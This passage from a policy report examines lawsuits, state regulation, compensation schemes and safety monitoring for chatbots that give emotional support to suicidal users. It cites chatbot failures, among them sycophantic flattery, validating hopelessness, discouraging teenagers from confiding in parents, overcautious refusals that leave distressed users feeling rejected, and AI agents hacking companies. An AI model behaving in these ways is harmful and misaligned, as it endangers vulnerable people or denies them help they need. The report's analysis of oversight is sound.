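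| August 2026 | OpenAI introduces a version of ChatGPT for teenagers | Timing only |

OpenAI said in early September that it was already working on these protections. That is plausible, because a company can't build parental controls from scratch in a month. The lawsuit more likely affected when OpenAI announced and finished the protections than whether it began working on them. Internal messages could settle the question, and the families' lawyers may eventually obtain some.

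Companies sometimes change their policies without being sued. In the same month as the Raine complaint, Meta restricted how its chatbots talk to teenagers about suicide and romance after Reuters published the company's internal guidelines. The whole industry was under public pressure that summer, so a change that followed a particular lawsuit may have had other causes.

### Whether the app is a product and its output speech

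Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss Garcia's lawsuit, mainly arguing that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all her claims and that product liability law did not apply because the app was a service rather than a product. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) rejected both arguments for the time being. A judge has to treat the plaintiff's factual allegations as true at that stage, so Conway did not decide whether the app contributed to Sewell's death.

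She accepted that the company could defend its users' free speech right to receive what the characters wrote, as courts had allowed a beer seller to defend its customers' rights. But she found that the company had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining what makes a language model's words expressive.

Judge Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett. Barrett suggested that an algorithm may carry out a human choice when a company programs it to remove posts that take a particular position, but that this is less clear when the company leaves the judgement to a language model. Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" that Character.AI's output was speech at that stage, so the company could raise the argument again.

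To decide whether the chatbot app was a product, Conway had to reconcile two lines of earlier cases. Judges had refused to treat the ideas in video games or the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons as products. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product when a person struck by a Lyft driver claimed that the app's design had distracted the driver. Conway divided Garcia's complaints in the same way, treating sexual conversations and remarks about suicide as content, and the lack of age checks, the missing tools for reporting problems and the characters' human mannerisms as design choices. She ruled that the chatbot app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in its design rather than from ideas or expressions in it.

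The distinction between design and speech is hard to apply to a chatbot. A character types "Uhm" because the company designed it to seem human, but the user encounters that design only as words. The distinction is much clearer for age checks or parental alerts, which a company can add without deciding what a character may say. Families' lawyers therefore have a reason to focus on such features, and legislators have regulated many of them.

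Conway also let claims against Google proceed, on the theory that it had supplied components and knowingly assisted. She found that by releasing the app, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She dismissed a claim that they had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the American free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory. She did postpone the hardest question, although the company had given her little help in answering it. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling, and other judges don't have to follow it.

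*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, predicted that the decision would lead lawyers to bring more cases, and more followed. The Raines sued OpenAI three months later, and *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) counted seven more suits against the company in November. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reported more than 20 by June 2026. The ruling may have encouraged these families to sue, but the publicity may have too, and many more people were using chatbots by then.

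Stan also writes that courts have rejected Section 230 as a defence for chatbots. Section 230 is the American statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The companies relied mainly on other arguments in Garcia, so Conway's ruling is weak support for Stan's claim.

### Settlement, bankruptcy and the absence of a verdict

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's. Conway then dismissed Garcia's lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The terms are confidential, so the public doesn't know what the families received or whether the companies promised to change anything. Because the cases settled, neither company had to defend its conduct to a jury.

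Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It plans to sell its business under court supervision, and Disney has offered $20 million for a licence to some of its intellectual property. The company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

The company's finances suggest that lawsuits were not the main cause. Bot Mutiny, citing figures 404 Media found in the court papers, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing between January and August 2026, about $7 million a month. Its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. It would have lost money even if nobody had sued, although the lawsuits added legal costs and the ban on minors may have reduced its income.

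A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against a company, and families with unsettled claims have to wait for payment alongside the company's other creditors. CNN reports that Character Technologies has between $50 million and $100 million in assets and more than $50 million in debt. Small companies can therefore release a dangerous product without having enough money to pay for the harm it causes.

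The bankruptcy could also let a buyer acquire the private conversations of millions of people, including children. On 14 October, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Deleting the conversations would protect users' privacy but destroy evidence that families and researchers need. The court could instead have an independent custodian preserve the records under strict limits on access.

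As of mid-October 2026, no court appeared to have found a chatbot company liable for a user's death. Garcia's case had settled, and the families' cases against OpenAI were still pending in San Francisco, where the court was coordinating many of them.

### The states' lawsuits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to Stan, the state alleges that ChatGPT is unsafe, played a part in mass shootings and led some users to take their own lives. The state wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, and the penalties could reach billions of dollars.

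Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they allege ChatGPT coaches people to kill themselves and encourages paranoia, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents or friends what they have told the chatbot. The states also complain about AI agents that hacked into other companies, which is unrelated to emotional support.

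These eight lawsuits rely on consumer-protection laws. A state can generally win such a case by proving that a company deceived people or treated them unfairly, without proving that its product caused a particular death. That avoids much of the difficulty described in earlier sections, but if Iowa wins because OpenAI exaggerated its testing, we still won't know how many deaths ChatGPT caused.

The allegations may also be out of date. The Associated Press notes that they might all concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced its version for teenagers. The states reply that it is far from clear whether the current version is any less dangerous.

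A large settlement with states can change a company's behaviour more than a settlement with a family can. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI now says it wants policies that apply to the entire industry. A company that has to pay for safeguards has good reason to want its rivals to pay for them too. This can spread useful rules, but also rules that only large companies can afford.

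### What lawsuits reveal and whom they leave out

Lawsuits can uncover facts that surveys and clinical trials cannot. In discovery, the stage when each side must give the other relevant evidence, a family's lawyers can demand safety tests, internal warnings and records of which model generated each reply, and can question employees under oath. A company can refuse to give researchers the same material. But records often stay confidential during a case, and if the case settles early, the family's lawyers may never see them.

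A lawsuit can also compensate a family for its loss and give a company a financial reason to fix a known defect. The company may act before any verdict if it expects to pay damages for the next death.

But lawyers choose their cases. AEI, an American think tank that favours free markets, describes law firms that advertise for people harmed by chatbots. A lawyer paid a share of any award will prefer a young victim, a disturbing transcript, a wealthy defendant and few other explanations for the death. Tech Justice Law (2026), announcing a suit over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, emphasises that he had no history of mental health problems. That makes the allegation against ChatGPT more persuasive, but many of the people at greatest risk do have such a history. Policymakers who learn about chatbots mainly from lawsuits will see too few cases like theirs.

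The other omission is the people who lose help because of a restriction. Suppose a company can offer either of two versions of a chatbot, and each death a version causes costs it an average of $10 million (an invented figure) in damages and legal fees.

| | Existing version | Colder version |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths caused in a year | 5 | 1 |
| Deaths averted in a year | 8 | 2 |
| Net effect compared with no chatbot | 3 fewer deaths | 1 fewer death |
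| Cost of lawsuits | $50 million | $10 million |

A company that considered only its legal costs would choose the colder version and save $40 million, but two more people would die each year. Their families would have little reason to sue, because they would probably never learn that a warmer reply could have made a difference. A version that caused one death and still averted eight would be better than both. However, it might take months to develop, while a company can make a chatbot colder in a day.

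Commercial pressure partly offsets this. In October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT quite restrictive out of concern for users' mental health. He said this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems, and that the company planned to relax the restrictions. 404 Media quotes a Character.AI user who thought a new model felt "lobotomized". Companies listen to customers who might leave. Someone who tried a chatbot once during a crisis and felt rejected is not a valuable customer, so neither lawsuits nor the market gives a company much reason to consider them.

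### Availability cascades

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how a few vivid cases can drive policy. They start from a finding in psychology that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. An availability cascade happens when people who express concern about a danger make others more aware of it, so more people find it plausible and express concern too.

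Kuran and Sunstein identify two processes that sustain public concern about a risk. In an informational cascade, people who know little about the risk assume that everyone else's concern is based on evidence, and their own concern then persuades others. In a reputational cascade, people who have doubts keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous. Kuran and Sunstein call activists, journalists and companies that deliberately start cascades "availability entrepreneurs".

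Parts of this fit the chatbot cases. Tech Justice Law credits its own lawsuits with raising public awareness and focusing the government's attention on harmful AI products. Hudon's media review found that news coverage concentrates on deaths that have led to lawsuits. Many Americans have formed a view about whether chatbots harm lonely people, although few have seen good evidence. A legislator would also find it hard to say in front of a bereaved mother that the same product may be keeping someone else's child alive.

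But the theory explains how a belief spreads, not whether it is true. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that cascades can draw attention to real, neglected dangers. The publicity about RotaShield, for example, mostly brought in reports of real cases. Anyone who dismisses concern about chatbots as a cascade still has to estimate how many deaths chatbots cause.

### Three earlier waves of litigation

American doctors began prescribing Bendectin for morning sickness in 1956, and more than 30 million women eventually took it. About 3% of babies have a birth defect, so 30 million pregnancies would include about 900,000 affected babies even if the drug were harmless. Some of their parents blamed Bendectin. By 1983, its maker, Merrell Dow, faced hundreds of lawsuits, and its insurance premium was reportedly about half of the drug's sales. The company stopped selling Bendectin that year.

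Many studies found no link between the morning sickness drug Bendectin and birth defects. In 1985, a jury considering more than 1,000 claims together decided that the drug had not caused them, and judges overturned nearly all the verdicts that individual families had won in separate trials. In 2003, Jeffrey Kutcher and colleagues reported that birth defects had not become less common after Bendectin was withdrawn, while hospital admissions for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy had doubled. No court had ordered the withdrawal, which left American women without an approved drug for morning sickness for 30 years, until the FDA approved one with the same two active ingredients in 2013.

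The lawsuits over DTP, a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, had a more useful result. A 1982 television documentary blamed the whooping cough component for brain damage in children. Manufacturers faced only a handful of suits a year in the late 1970s, but 255 in 1986. Some companies stopped making the vaccine. One that remained raised its price to $11.40 a dose and set aside about $8 of that for lawsuits.

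Later research did not support the claim that DTP caused lasting brain damage. In 2006, Samuel Berkovic and colleagues tested 14 patients whose severe epilepsy and disability had been blamed on vaccination, and found that 11 had mutations in the same gene. But the vaccine did cause fevers and some short-lived seizures, and in the 1990s American doctors switched to a version with milder side effects.

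In 1986, Congress responded to the shortage with a no-fault compensation scheme. The same law required doctors to report certain problems after vaccination, and the government set up VAERS in 1990 to collect the reports. The lawsuits were based largely on a mistaken belief about one vaccine, but they contributed to a reporting system that later helped investigators discover the danger of RotaShield, a different vaccine.

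Scientists linked smoking to lung cancer decades before lawsuits against tobacco companies succeeded. Researchers had published strong evidence by 1950 that smoking causes the disease, and the US Surgeon General accepted it in 1964. But smokers and their families lost almost every case until the 1990s, partly because juries believed smokers had chosen the risk. Then nearly every state sued. Minnesota's lawsuit alone forced the companies to produce more than 30 million pages of internal documents, and the 1998 settlement kept them open to the public. In 2006, a federal judge found that the companies had spent decades deceiving people about the dangers of smoking.

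Nobody could have told from the number of lawsuits that cigarettes were dangerous and Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug, was apparently harmless. Families sued over Bendectin in large numbers, while for decades smokers won almost nothing from companies whose product was killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. Good studies that compared users with similar non-users showed the difference. Those studies don't exist yet for chatbots, so people who liken them to either product are guessing.

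The tobacco litigation suggests that families' lawyers could help the wider public by refusing to settle unless the company's safety records are published, with users' private details removed. Many families would understandably prefer a larger payment now to a long fight over documents. State attorneys general are better placed to hold out for the records because they aren't waiting for compensation for a child's death.

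### Whether a compensation fund would work

The vaccine scheme pays families without making them prove that a manufacturer was at fault. It is funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the dose protects against. Officials keep a table of injuries and time limits, and they presume that the vaccine caused any listed injury that appears within its limit. For rotavirus vaccines, one listed injury is intussusception within 21 days. The scheme pays up to $250,000 for a death.

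A similar fund for chatbots would pay families sooner and spare them years of hostile questions about their child's mental health. Companies would have less reason to make chatbots cold for fear of a huge verdict. The fund could also require companies to report deaths and supply transcripts, as the 1986 law required doctors to report problems.

The main difficulty is deciding whom to pay. About 115 million American adults use ChatGPT. If they die by suicide at the general rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, and the fund paid every family $250,000:

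expected deaths = 115,000,000 × (14 / 100,000) ≈ 16,000 a year

cost = 16,000 × $250,000 = $4 billion a year

The fund would cost about $35 a year for each user. If ChatGPT raised users' risk by 1%, it would cause about 160 net extra deaths, and 99% of the money would go to families whose loss it had not caused. The fund could instead pay each family in proportion to the probability of causation, but nobody knows the relative risk needed to calculate that probability.

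A more workable table could list serious failures rather than injuries. Officials might presume that a chatbot contributed to a death if the transcript showed that, in the week before, it had encouraged the person to die or advised them not to tell anyone. Some families would receive money for a death that would have happened anyway, as also happens with vaccine compensation.

A no-fault fund for AI also faces stronger objections of principle. Congress protected vaccine makers because children needed the vaccines and companies were abandoning the market. Nobody has shown that AI emotional support is similarly valuable, and large AI companies aren't withdrawing because of lawsuits. A fund would also remove the need to investigate what a company knew, so a chatbot maker with something to hide would favour it. If every company paid the same amount per user, the most careful would subsidise the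 least careful. Charging higher rates to companies with more failures would discourage them from detecting those failures.

### Whether a safe harbour would work

A legislature might create a safe harbour, which would shield companies from some lawsuits if they had tested their chatbots for dangerous replies, offered help in a crisis and submitted to outside audits. Companies would know which standards they had to meet, and they would have less reason to make their chatbots refuse every difficult conversation.

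Whether legal protection makes chatbots safer depends on the standard companies must meet to earn it. All 17 chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested referred a suicidal user to outside help at least once. If that were enough, all their makers would qualify without having to improve. A standard that specified exact wording could also prevent companies from trying something better. Companies would also try to influence the standard. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape states' chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products.

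A narrow safe harbour is more promising than a fund because it doesn't require anyone to decide what caused each death. It could limit punitive damages, which courts award to punish a company, while letting families recover their actual losses. To qualify, a company would have to keep its conversation records for a fixed period, give a dead user's family access to that person's transcripts, and let independent researchers compare outcomes between users and non-users. It would lose the protection if it concealed a danger or released a new model without repeating its tests. Some users would not have wanted their parents to read what they wrote, so the law would need to let adults refuse family access in advance.

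## Monitoring after the decision and revising it

Any decision about AI emotional support depends on uncertain numbers, so whoever makes it needs a way to find out whether it was wrong. Drug regulators use post-market surveillance, the systematic tracking of a product's harms after release. This includes spontaneous reports, but a plan that can change a decision must also count outcomes in a defined group of users, compare them with a baseline, and commit someone to act on the result.

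### Writing the plan before the data arrive

The first step is to name outcomes that can be counted, such as hospital emergency visits for self-harm within 30 days of someone using a chatbot, rather than something as broad as "user safety". The plan should also measure at least one benefit, because a version of the chatbot that is slightly safer in a crisis might comfort far fewer people.

Each outcome then needs a comparison group, a data source, a threshold and a person who must act. The thresholds and deadlines in this example are invented.

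| Outcome | Comparison | Data arrive within | Threshold | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous replies | Users of the previous version | Hours | Twice the previous rate | The lab's safety lead withdraws the version that day |
| Emergency visits for self-harm | Users randomly left on the previous version | Months | Strong evidence of a 20% rise | The lab stops the rollout and tells the regulator within two days |
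| Suicides | The same users, and similar non-users | A year or more | Strong evidence of a 10% rise | The regulator reviews the restrictions within 30 days |
| Depression scores in a random sample | Users randomly left on the previous version | Weeks | One point worse on the PHQ-9 | The lab revises the model |

Everyone should agree on the thresholds before seeing any results, since people who dislike a result can find a reason to wait another month. A lab that earns money from a popular version has an especially strong incentive to wait. One remedy is to withdraw the version by default when a threshold is crossed, unless the named person explains in writing why the alarm is false. The plan should also specify what evidence would justify relaxing a restriction, because otherwise a warning or an age limit may stay in place after the reasons for it no longer apply.

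### Looking repeatedly without multiplying false alarms

Investigators want to check the data every week, but each check is another chance to find harm where there is none. If a product is harmless and they test the accumulating data at the usual 5% level each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten equally spaced checks and 32% after fifty.

Sequential testing solves this by requiring stronger evidence each time the data are checked. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it during the Second World War for inspecting military supplies. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of American health plans that works with CDC, now uses versions of it to monitor new vaccines. This monitoring helped investigators discover that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox led to about one more fever-related seizure per 2,300 toddlers than two separate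 injections did.

The simplest version compares two possibilities, such as a vaccine that has no effect and one that doubles the risk. After each batch of data, analysts calculate how many times more probable the observed number of cases would be if the risk had doubled:

likelihood ratio = 2^(observed cases) × e^(−expected cases)

If the vaccine has no effect, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. Analysts can therefore check it as often as they like and raise an alarm only if it reaches 20.

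At the base rate CDC used for RotaShield, about one infant in 100,000 would develop intussusception in the week after a dose by chance. Suppose doctors give 100,000 doses a month, and the cases accumulate as follows (the observed numbers are invented):

| Month | Expected so far | Observed so far | Likelihood ratio | Ordinary p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.2 | 0.14 |
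| 3 | 3 | 7 | 6.4 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 18.8 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 5 | 12 | 27.6 | 0.005 |

The sequential test would raise the alarm in month 5, compared with month 3 for an ordinary test run every month, but it produces fewer false alarms. The delay is much shorter when the effect is large. Five cases in the first week, when analysts expected 0.25, would give a ratio of about 25 and trigger the alarm immediately.

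Testing several outcomes raises the chance of a false alarm, just as looking at the data several times does. A plan with four outcomes could keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% by raising the threshold for each from 20 to 80.

For a chatbot, investigators would look for smaller increases. If the chatbot raised the risk of suicide by 10%, a test designed for that increase would need about 620 expected deaths, on average, to reach a ratio of 20. At 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, that would require following 4.4 million users for a year, or 10 million for a little over five months. If there were 20 attempts for each death and hospitals recorded every one, following 10 million users could detect a 10% rise in attempts in about eight days.

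However, sequential testing protects only against false alarms caused by chance. If investigators underestimate the expected number of deaths by 10%, a harmless chatbot will set off the alarm as reliably as one that raises the risk by about 10% would with a correct estimate. Weekly checks make good comparison groups more important, because even a small bias will eventually push the results past any threshold.

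### Updates and staged release

Frequent updates make such tests even harder. If a lab replaced its model every six weeks, testing each version separately for a 10% rise in suicide would require about 38 million linked users. Investigators could combine similar versions, but a small update can matter a great deal, as when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

Labs can compensate for this with staged release. They give a new version to a random 1% of users, then perhaps 10%, and then everyone. Random assignment removes confounding by indication, because users don't choose which version they get. If 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, 1% is 12 million. At OpenAI's 2025 rate, about 18,000 of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week. Suppose the old version would give 1% of those users a dangerous reply and the new one would give 2%. The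 new version would then give dangerous replies to 360 people that week instead of 180. A lab that could reliably recognise such replies would usually detect the difference within a day.

Deaths are much slower to appear in the data. Among those 12 million users, we would expect about 21 suicides a week at the world rate. If the new version doubled that rate, three days of deaths would usually be enough to reveal it, but a coroner may take months to record a death as suicide. By then the lab may have replaced the version twice. So the lab has to decide whether to withdraw a version by looking at its replies, then use the death records later to check whether it was watching for the right kind of reply.

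A staged release can easily measure the wrong thing, and one that measures only whether users like a model may favour a model that harms them. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update within days. The company later said that its pre-release tests had looked good and that users in a small comparison seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

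Some harms also take longer to appear than a staged release lasts. If a chatbot gradually replaces someone's friends, a week of data won't show it. To detect such harms, a lab could leave a random 1% of users on the older version for several months. That is easy to justify when the lab doesn't know which version is better, but much harder when it believes the older one is dangerous.

### Simulated conversations as an early warning

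Before releasing a version of the chatbot, a lab can test it on simulated users. One language model plays a person in distress, the chatbot replies, and another model, the judge, grades the conversation. This takes hours and puts nobody in danger.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked whether clinicians agree with the grades from one such test, VERA-MH. Spring Health, an American mental health company, developed the test and employed the clinicians. The team simulated 90 conversations between ten kinds of user and three general-purpose chatbots. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five points, including whether the chatbot noticed the danger, asked about it directly and guided the user to human help.

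The clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.77, and the main judge's agreement with their majority view was 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Replacing the judge with a model from another company made little difference. This is good evidence that software can apply the clinicians' scoring rules about as consistently as they can, but weaker evidence that the rules are right. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between best practice and high potential for harm.

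The judges also missed some of the worst behaviour, catching 77% to 85% of the ratings in which most clinicians saw high potential for harm, depending on the model. The simulated users were even less convincing. Clinicians rated the realism of the users' communication at 2.9 out of 5 on average, and the users' openness about their distress matched the researchers' instructions in only 36.5% of ratings. People who only hint at suicide are the hardest to recognise, so a test that doesn't reliably include them may make a chatbot look safer than it is.

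As the rule of three implies, a small test can also miss failures that are rare but still numerous in a product with many users. If a chatbot fails in one crisis conversation in 1,000, a test of 300 conversations has about a 74% chance of finding no failure. Running each test question 100 times helps find failures that occur only some of the time, but it can't reveal problems with kinds of messages that the test leaves out.

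Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Beyond Simulations* and propose auditing real conversations instead. They examined 20,000 conversations with Slingshot AI's chatbot Ash, from users who had agreed to share their data. A language model searched for signs of suicide or self-harm, and psychologists reviewed conversations that it had flagged but Ash's separate safety software had not. They found no case where a user at risk of suicide was not given crisis resources, but three mentions of non-suicidal self-harm received none.

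Three in 20,000 conversations is 150 per million. The psychologists saw only what the language model had flagged, so anything that both systems missed was not counted, and the team calls its estimate a lower bound. Four of the six authors, including the lead author, worked for Slingshot.

The same paper reports that Ash produced far less harmful content than three versions of GPT-5 on published tests. But one of these tests counted only whether a model directly answered a question about suicide. Ash directly answered about 5% of the questions that clinicians considered very low risk, while all three GPT models answered every one. Some of Ash's apparent advantage on that test came from avoiding questions that were probably safe to answer.

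### Testing companion apps as people use them

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested public chatbot products, including the characters and instructions that companies add for their customers. Many tests leave these out by sending messages straight to a model. The team, mostly from a Singapore government agency, ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each between the chatbots and simulated users. These users ranged from teenagers to an elderly widow, and were either thinking about suicide or explicitly planning it. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, assigned one or more "red flags" to harmful replies, such as those that validated hopelessness or discouraged human contact.

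| Product | Average red flags per conversation | Conversations with five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 17.4 | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 15.9 | 85.0% |
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 15.1 | 92.5% |
| Replika | 12.0 | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.5 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10.0% |

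The companion apps averaged 15.1 red flags and the general-purpose chatbots 5.0, but Grok, a general-purpose chatbot, did as badly as Replika, a companion app. A rule covering only companion apps would miss one of the worst performers. Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations but still gave many harmful replies. When simulated users moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, Replika's average rose from 6 red flags to 18, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3.

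The exact figures depend heavily on one judge, GPT-5.4. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the red flags, but the paper doesn't report checking GPT-5.4's ratings against the experts'. Bentley and colleagues did check their judges this way. I put little weight on the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but the gap between those two and the companion apps is so large that a different judge would probably find it too.

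The team collected the data between May and July 2026, and the results appeared in October. Companion apps change without public version numbers, so nobody outside the companies could tell whether the results still applied by then.

### OpenAI's scores on its own tests

OpenAI has published more test results than most companies, and they show how hard it is to track such scores over time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT's default model in August 2025 with the version introduced on 3 October. Soon afterwards, OpenAI retested both versions for the GPT-5.1 system card, the safety document published with that model. The scores are the percentage of replies that did not break OpenAI's rules.

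| Test | August, first card | October, first card | August, second card | October, second card | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm intent | 87.4 | 93.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.9 |
| Self-harm instructions | 80.5 | 89.0 | 85.8 | 94.3 | 95.0 |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 27.3 | 92.6 | 25.1 | 94.4 | 88.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7 | 97.6 | 68.8 | 98.6 | 94.5 |

The October version did far better than its predecessor on delusions and emotional reliance in both cards. But its six-point improvement on self-harm intent in the first card disappeared in the second. GPT-5.1 Instant then did worse than the version it replaced on two of the four tests, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer.

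OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on its main safety tests and did better on all six sets of tests for under-18s, which include self-harm and emotional reliance. The company warns readers not to compare scores from different cards, because it changes the tests, rules and graders between them. It also chooses difficult cases, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that one ordinary conversation in ten goes wrong. A regulator that wanted a consistent record could keep its own secret set of test conversations and run every new model on it.

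In October 2025, OpenAI also estimated that its improved model and other new safeguards had cut by 65% the rate at which replies about suicide and self-harm fell short of its standards in real use. It did not publish the rates before and after, so we can't tell whether the rate fell from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%. Clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If they considered half the replies acceptable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance alone.

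### Why a safer answer is not a death prevented

To estimate how many lives OpenAI's 65% reduction in inadequate replies saves, we would need to know how often an inadequate reply leads to a death. Suppose that 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and that 2% of them (an invented figure) used to receive an inadequate reply. A 65% reduction would lower that number from 24,000 people a week to 8,400, a difference of 15,600. If one inadequate reply in 10,000 led to a death, the reduction would prevent about 80 deaths a year. If one in a million did, it would prevent fewer than one. Tests of replies to simulated users can't show which rate is closer, because simulated users have no outcomes to measure after the conversation.

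A higher score might even accompany more deaths. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 clinicians and trainees played fictional clients and rated 829 replies from an open model, OLMo-2-32b. As the clients mentioned more risk factors, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking. A model that stops inviting people to talk gives few dangerous answers, so it could score well on a test that counts only those. But a person with nobody else to talk to might feel rejected by the same reply. Judd and colleagues tested only one model and say they can't show from their results how such replies affect individuals.

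Simulated tests are most useful for blocking a release. A model that gives dangerous advice to simulated users will probably give it to some real ones, so a lab shouldn't wait for deaths before fixing the model. Passing the tests is much weaker evidence of how a model will treat real users, so a regulator shouldn't lift a restriction because of it.

### Linking conversations to health and death records

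No single organisation can see both what people say to a chatbot and what happens to them. The lab has the conversations, the hours of use and the model version. Hospitals and insurers know who came in after self-harm, and death registries record who died and how. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. That policy is reasonable, but it means the company usually doesn't learn how a crisis ended.

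Researchers already link study participants to death records in many countries. For chatbots, it could work like this:

1. The company asks a random sample of adults for permission to link their usage to health and death records, preferably when they open an account rather than during a crisis.
2. It gives the names and birth dates of those who agree, each with a random study number, to an independent organisation.
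3. That organisation matches them with hospital and death records, then removes the names.
4. The company separately supplies a summary of each person's use under the same study number, such as weekly hours, model versions and safety flags, without the text of the conversations.
5. Researchers analyse the combined data on a secure computer and publish only totals.

The researchers never see names, and the company never learns who was admitted to hospital or died. Unusual combinations of dates and places could still identify people, so the organisation would also have to make these details less precise. Reading the conversations would require separate permission.

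If a company invited 100 million people and 5% agreed, researchers could follow five million users. At the general suicide rate, about 700 of them would die by suicide each year, enough for researchers to reliably detect an increase of roughly 11%. Combining this with staged release would be better, because the linked users would have received their versions at random.

Requiring consent makes the sample less representative. People who distrust the company, or who chose a chatbot because it was anonymous, will often refuse, and they may include many of those at highest risk. If the company released totals for those who refused, researchers could compare their hours of use and safety flags with those of people who consented. Many accounts contain only a nickname and an email address, which makes them hard to match to health records. Denmark would be a good place to start because its residents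 have a personal number that appears throughout their health records, and volunteers could supply it.

### What the law requires companies to report

About a dozen American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by mid-2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*. The table compares the reporting duties in three of these laws with the main incident-reporting rule in the European Union's AI Act.

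| Rule | Start | Products | What companies report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | First report due after 1 July 2027 | Companion chatbots | Number of crisis referrals; protocols | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which publishes the data |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Companion chatbots | The same, and how they respond if a user remains suicidal after a referral | The public |
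| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Companion chatbots | Number of crisis referrals; protocols | The public |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | December 2027 or August 2028, in practice | High-risk AI systems | Serious incidents, including deaths | National authorities or the EU's AI Office |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. They don't have to report how many users they had, how many people received the referrals or what happened to those people. A higher count could mean that users are more distressed, that the company has more users or that its detector is more sensitive. A chatbot that repeats its referral ten times in one conversation might add ten to the total. The statute also limits the report to the listed information, so a company that wanted to disclose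 deaths or hospital admissions would have to publish them elsewhere.

Oregon and Washington require companies to post the information online instead of sending it to a state agency, as Miller Nash's *Oregon’s new AI companion law* explains. Oregon's deadline is 31 December each year, according to the Oregon Legislature's *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary*. Oregon's question about users who remain suicidal after a referral is more useful than the count, because chatbots differ most in how they respond after a referral. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* reports that both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

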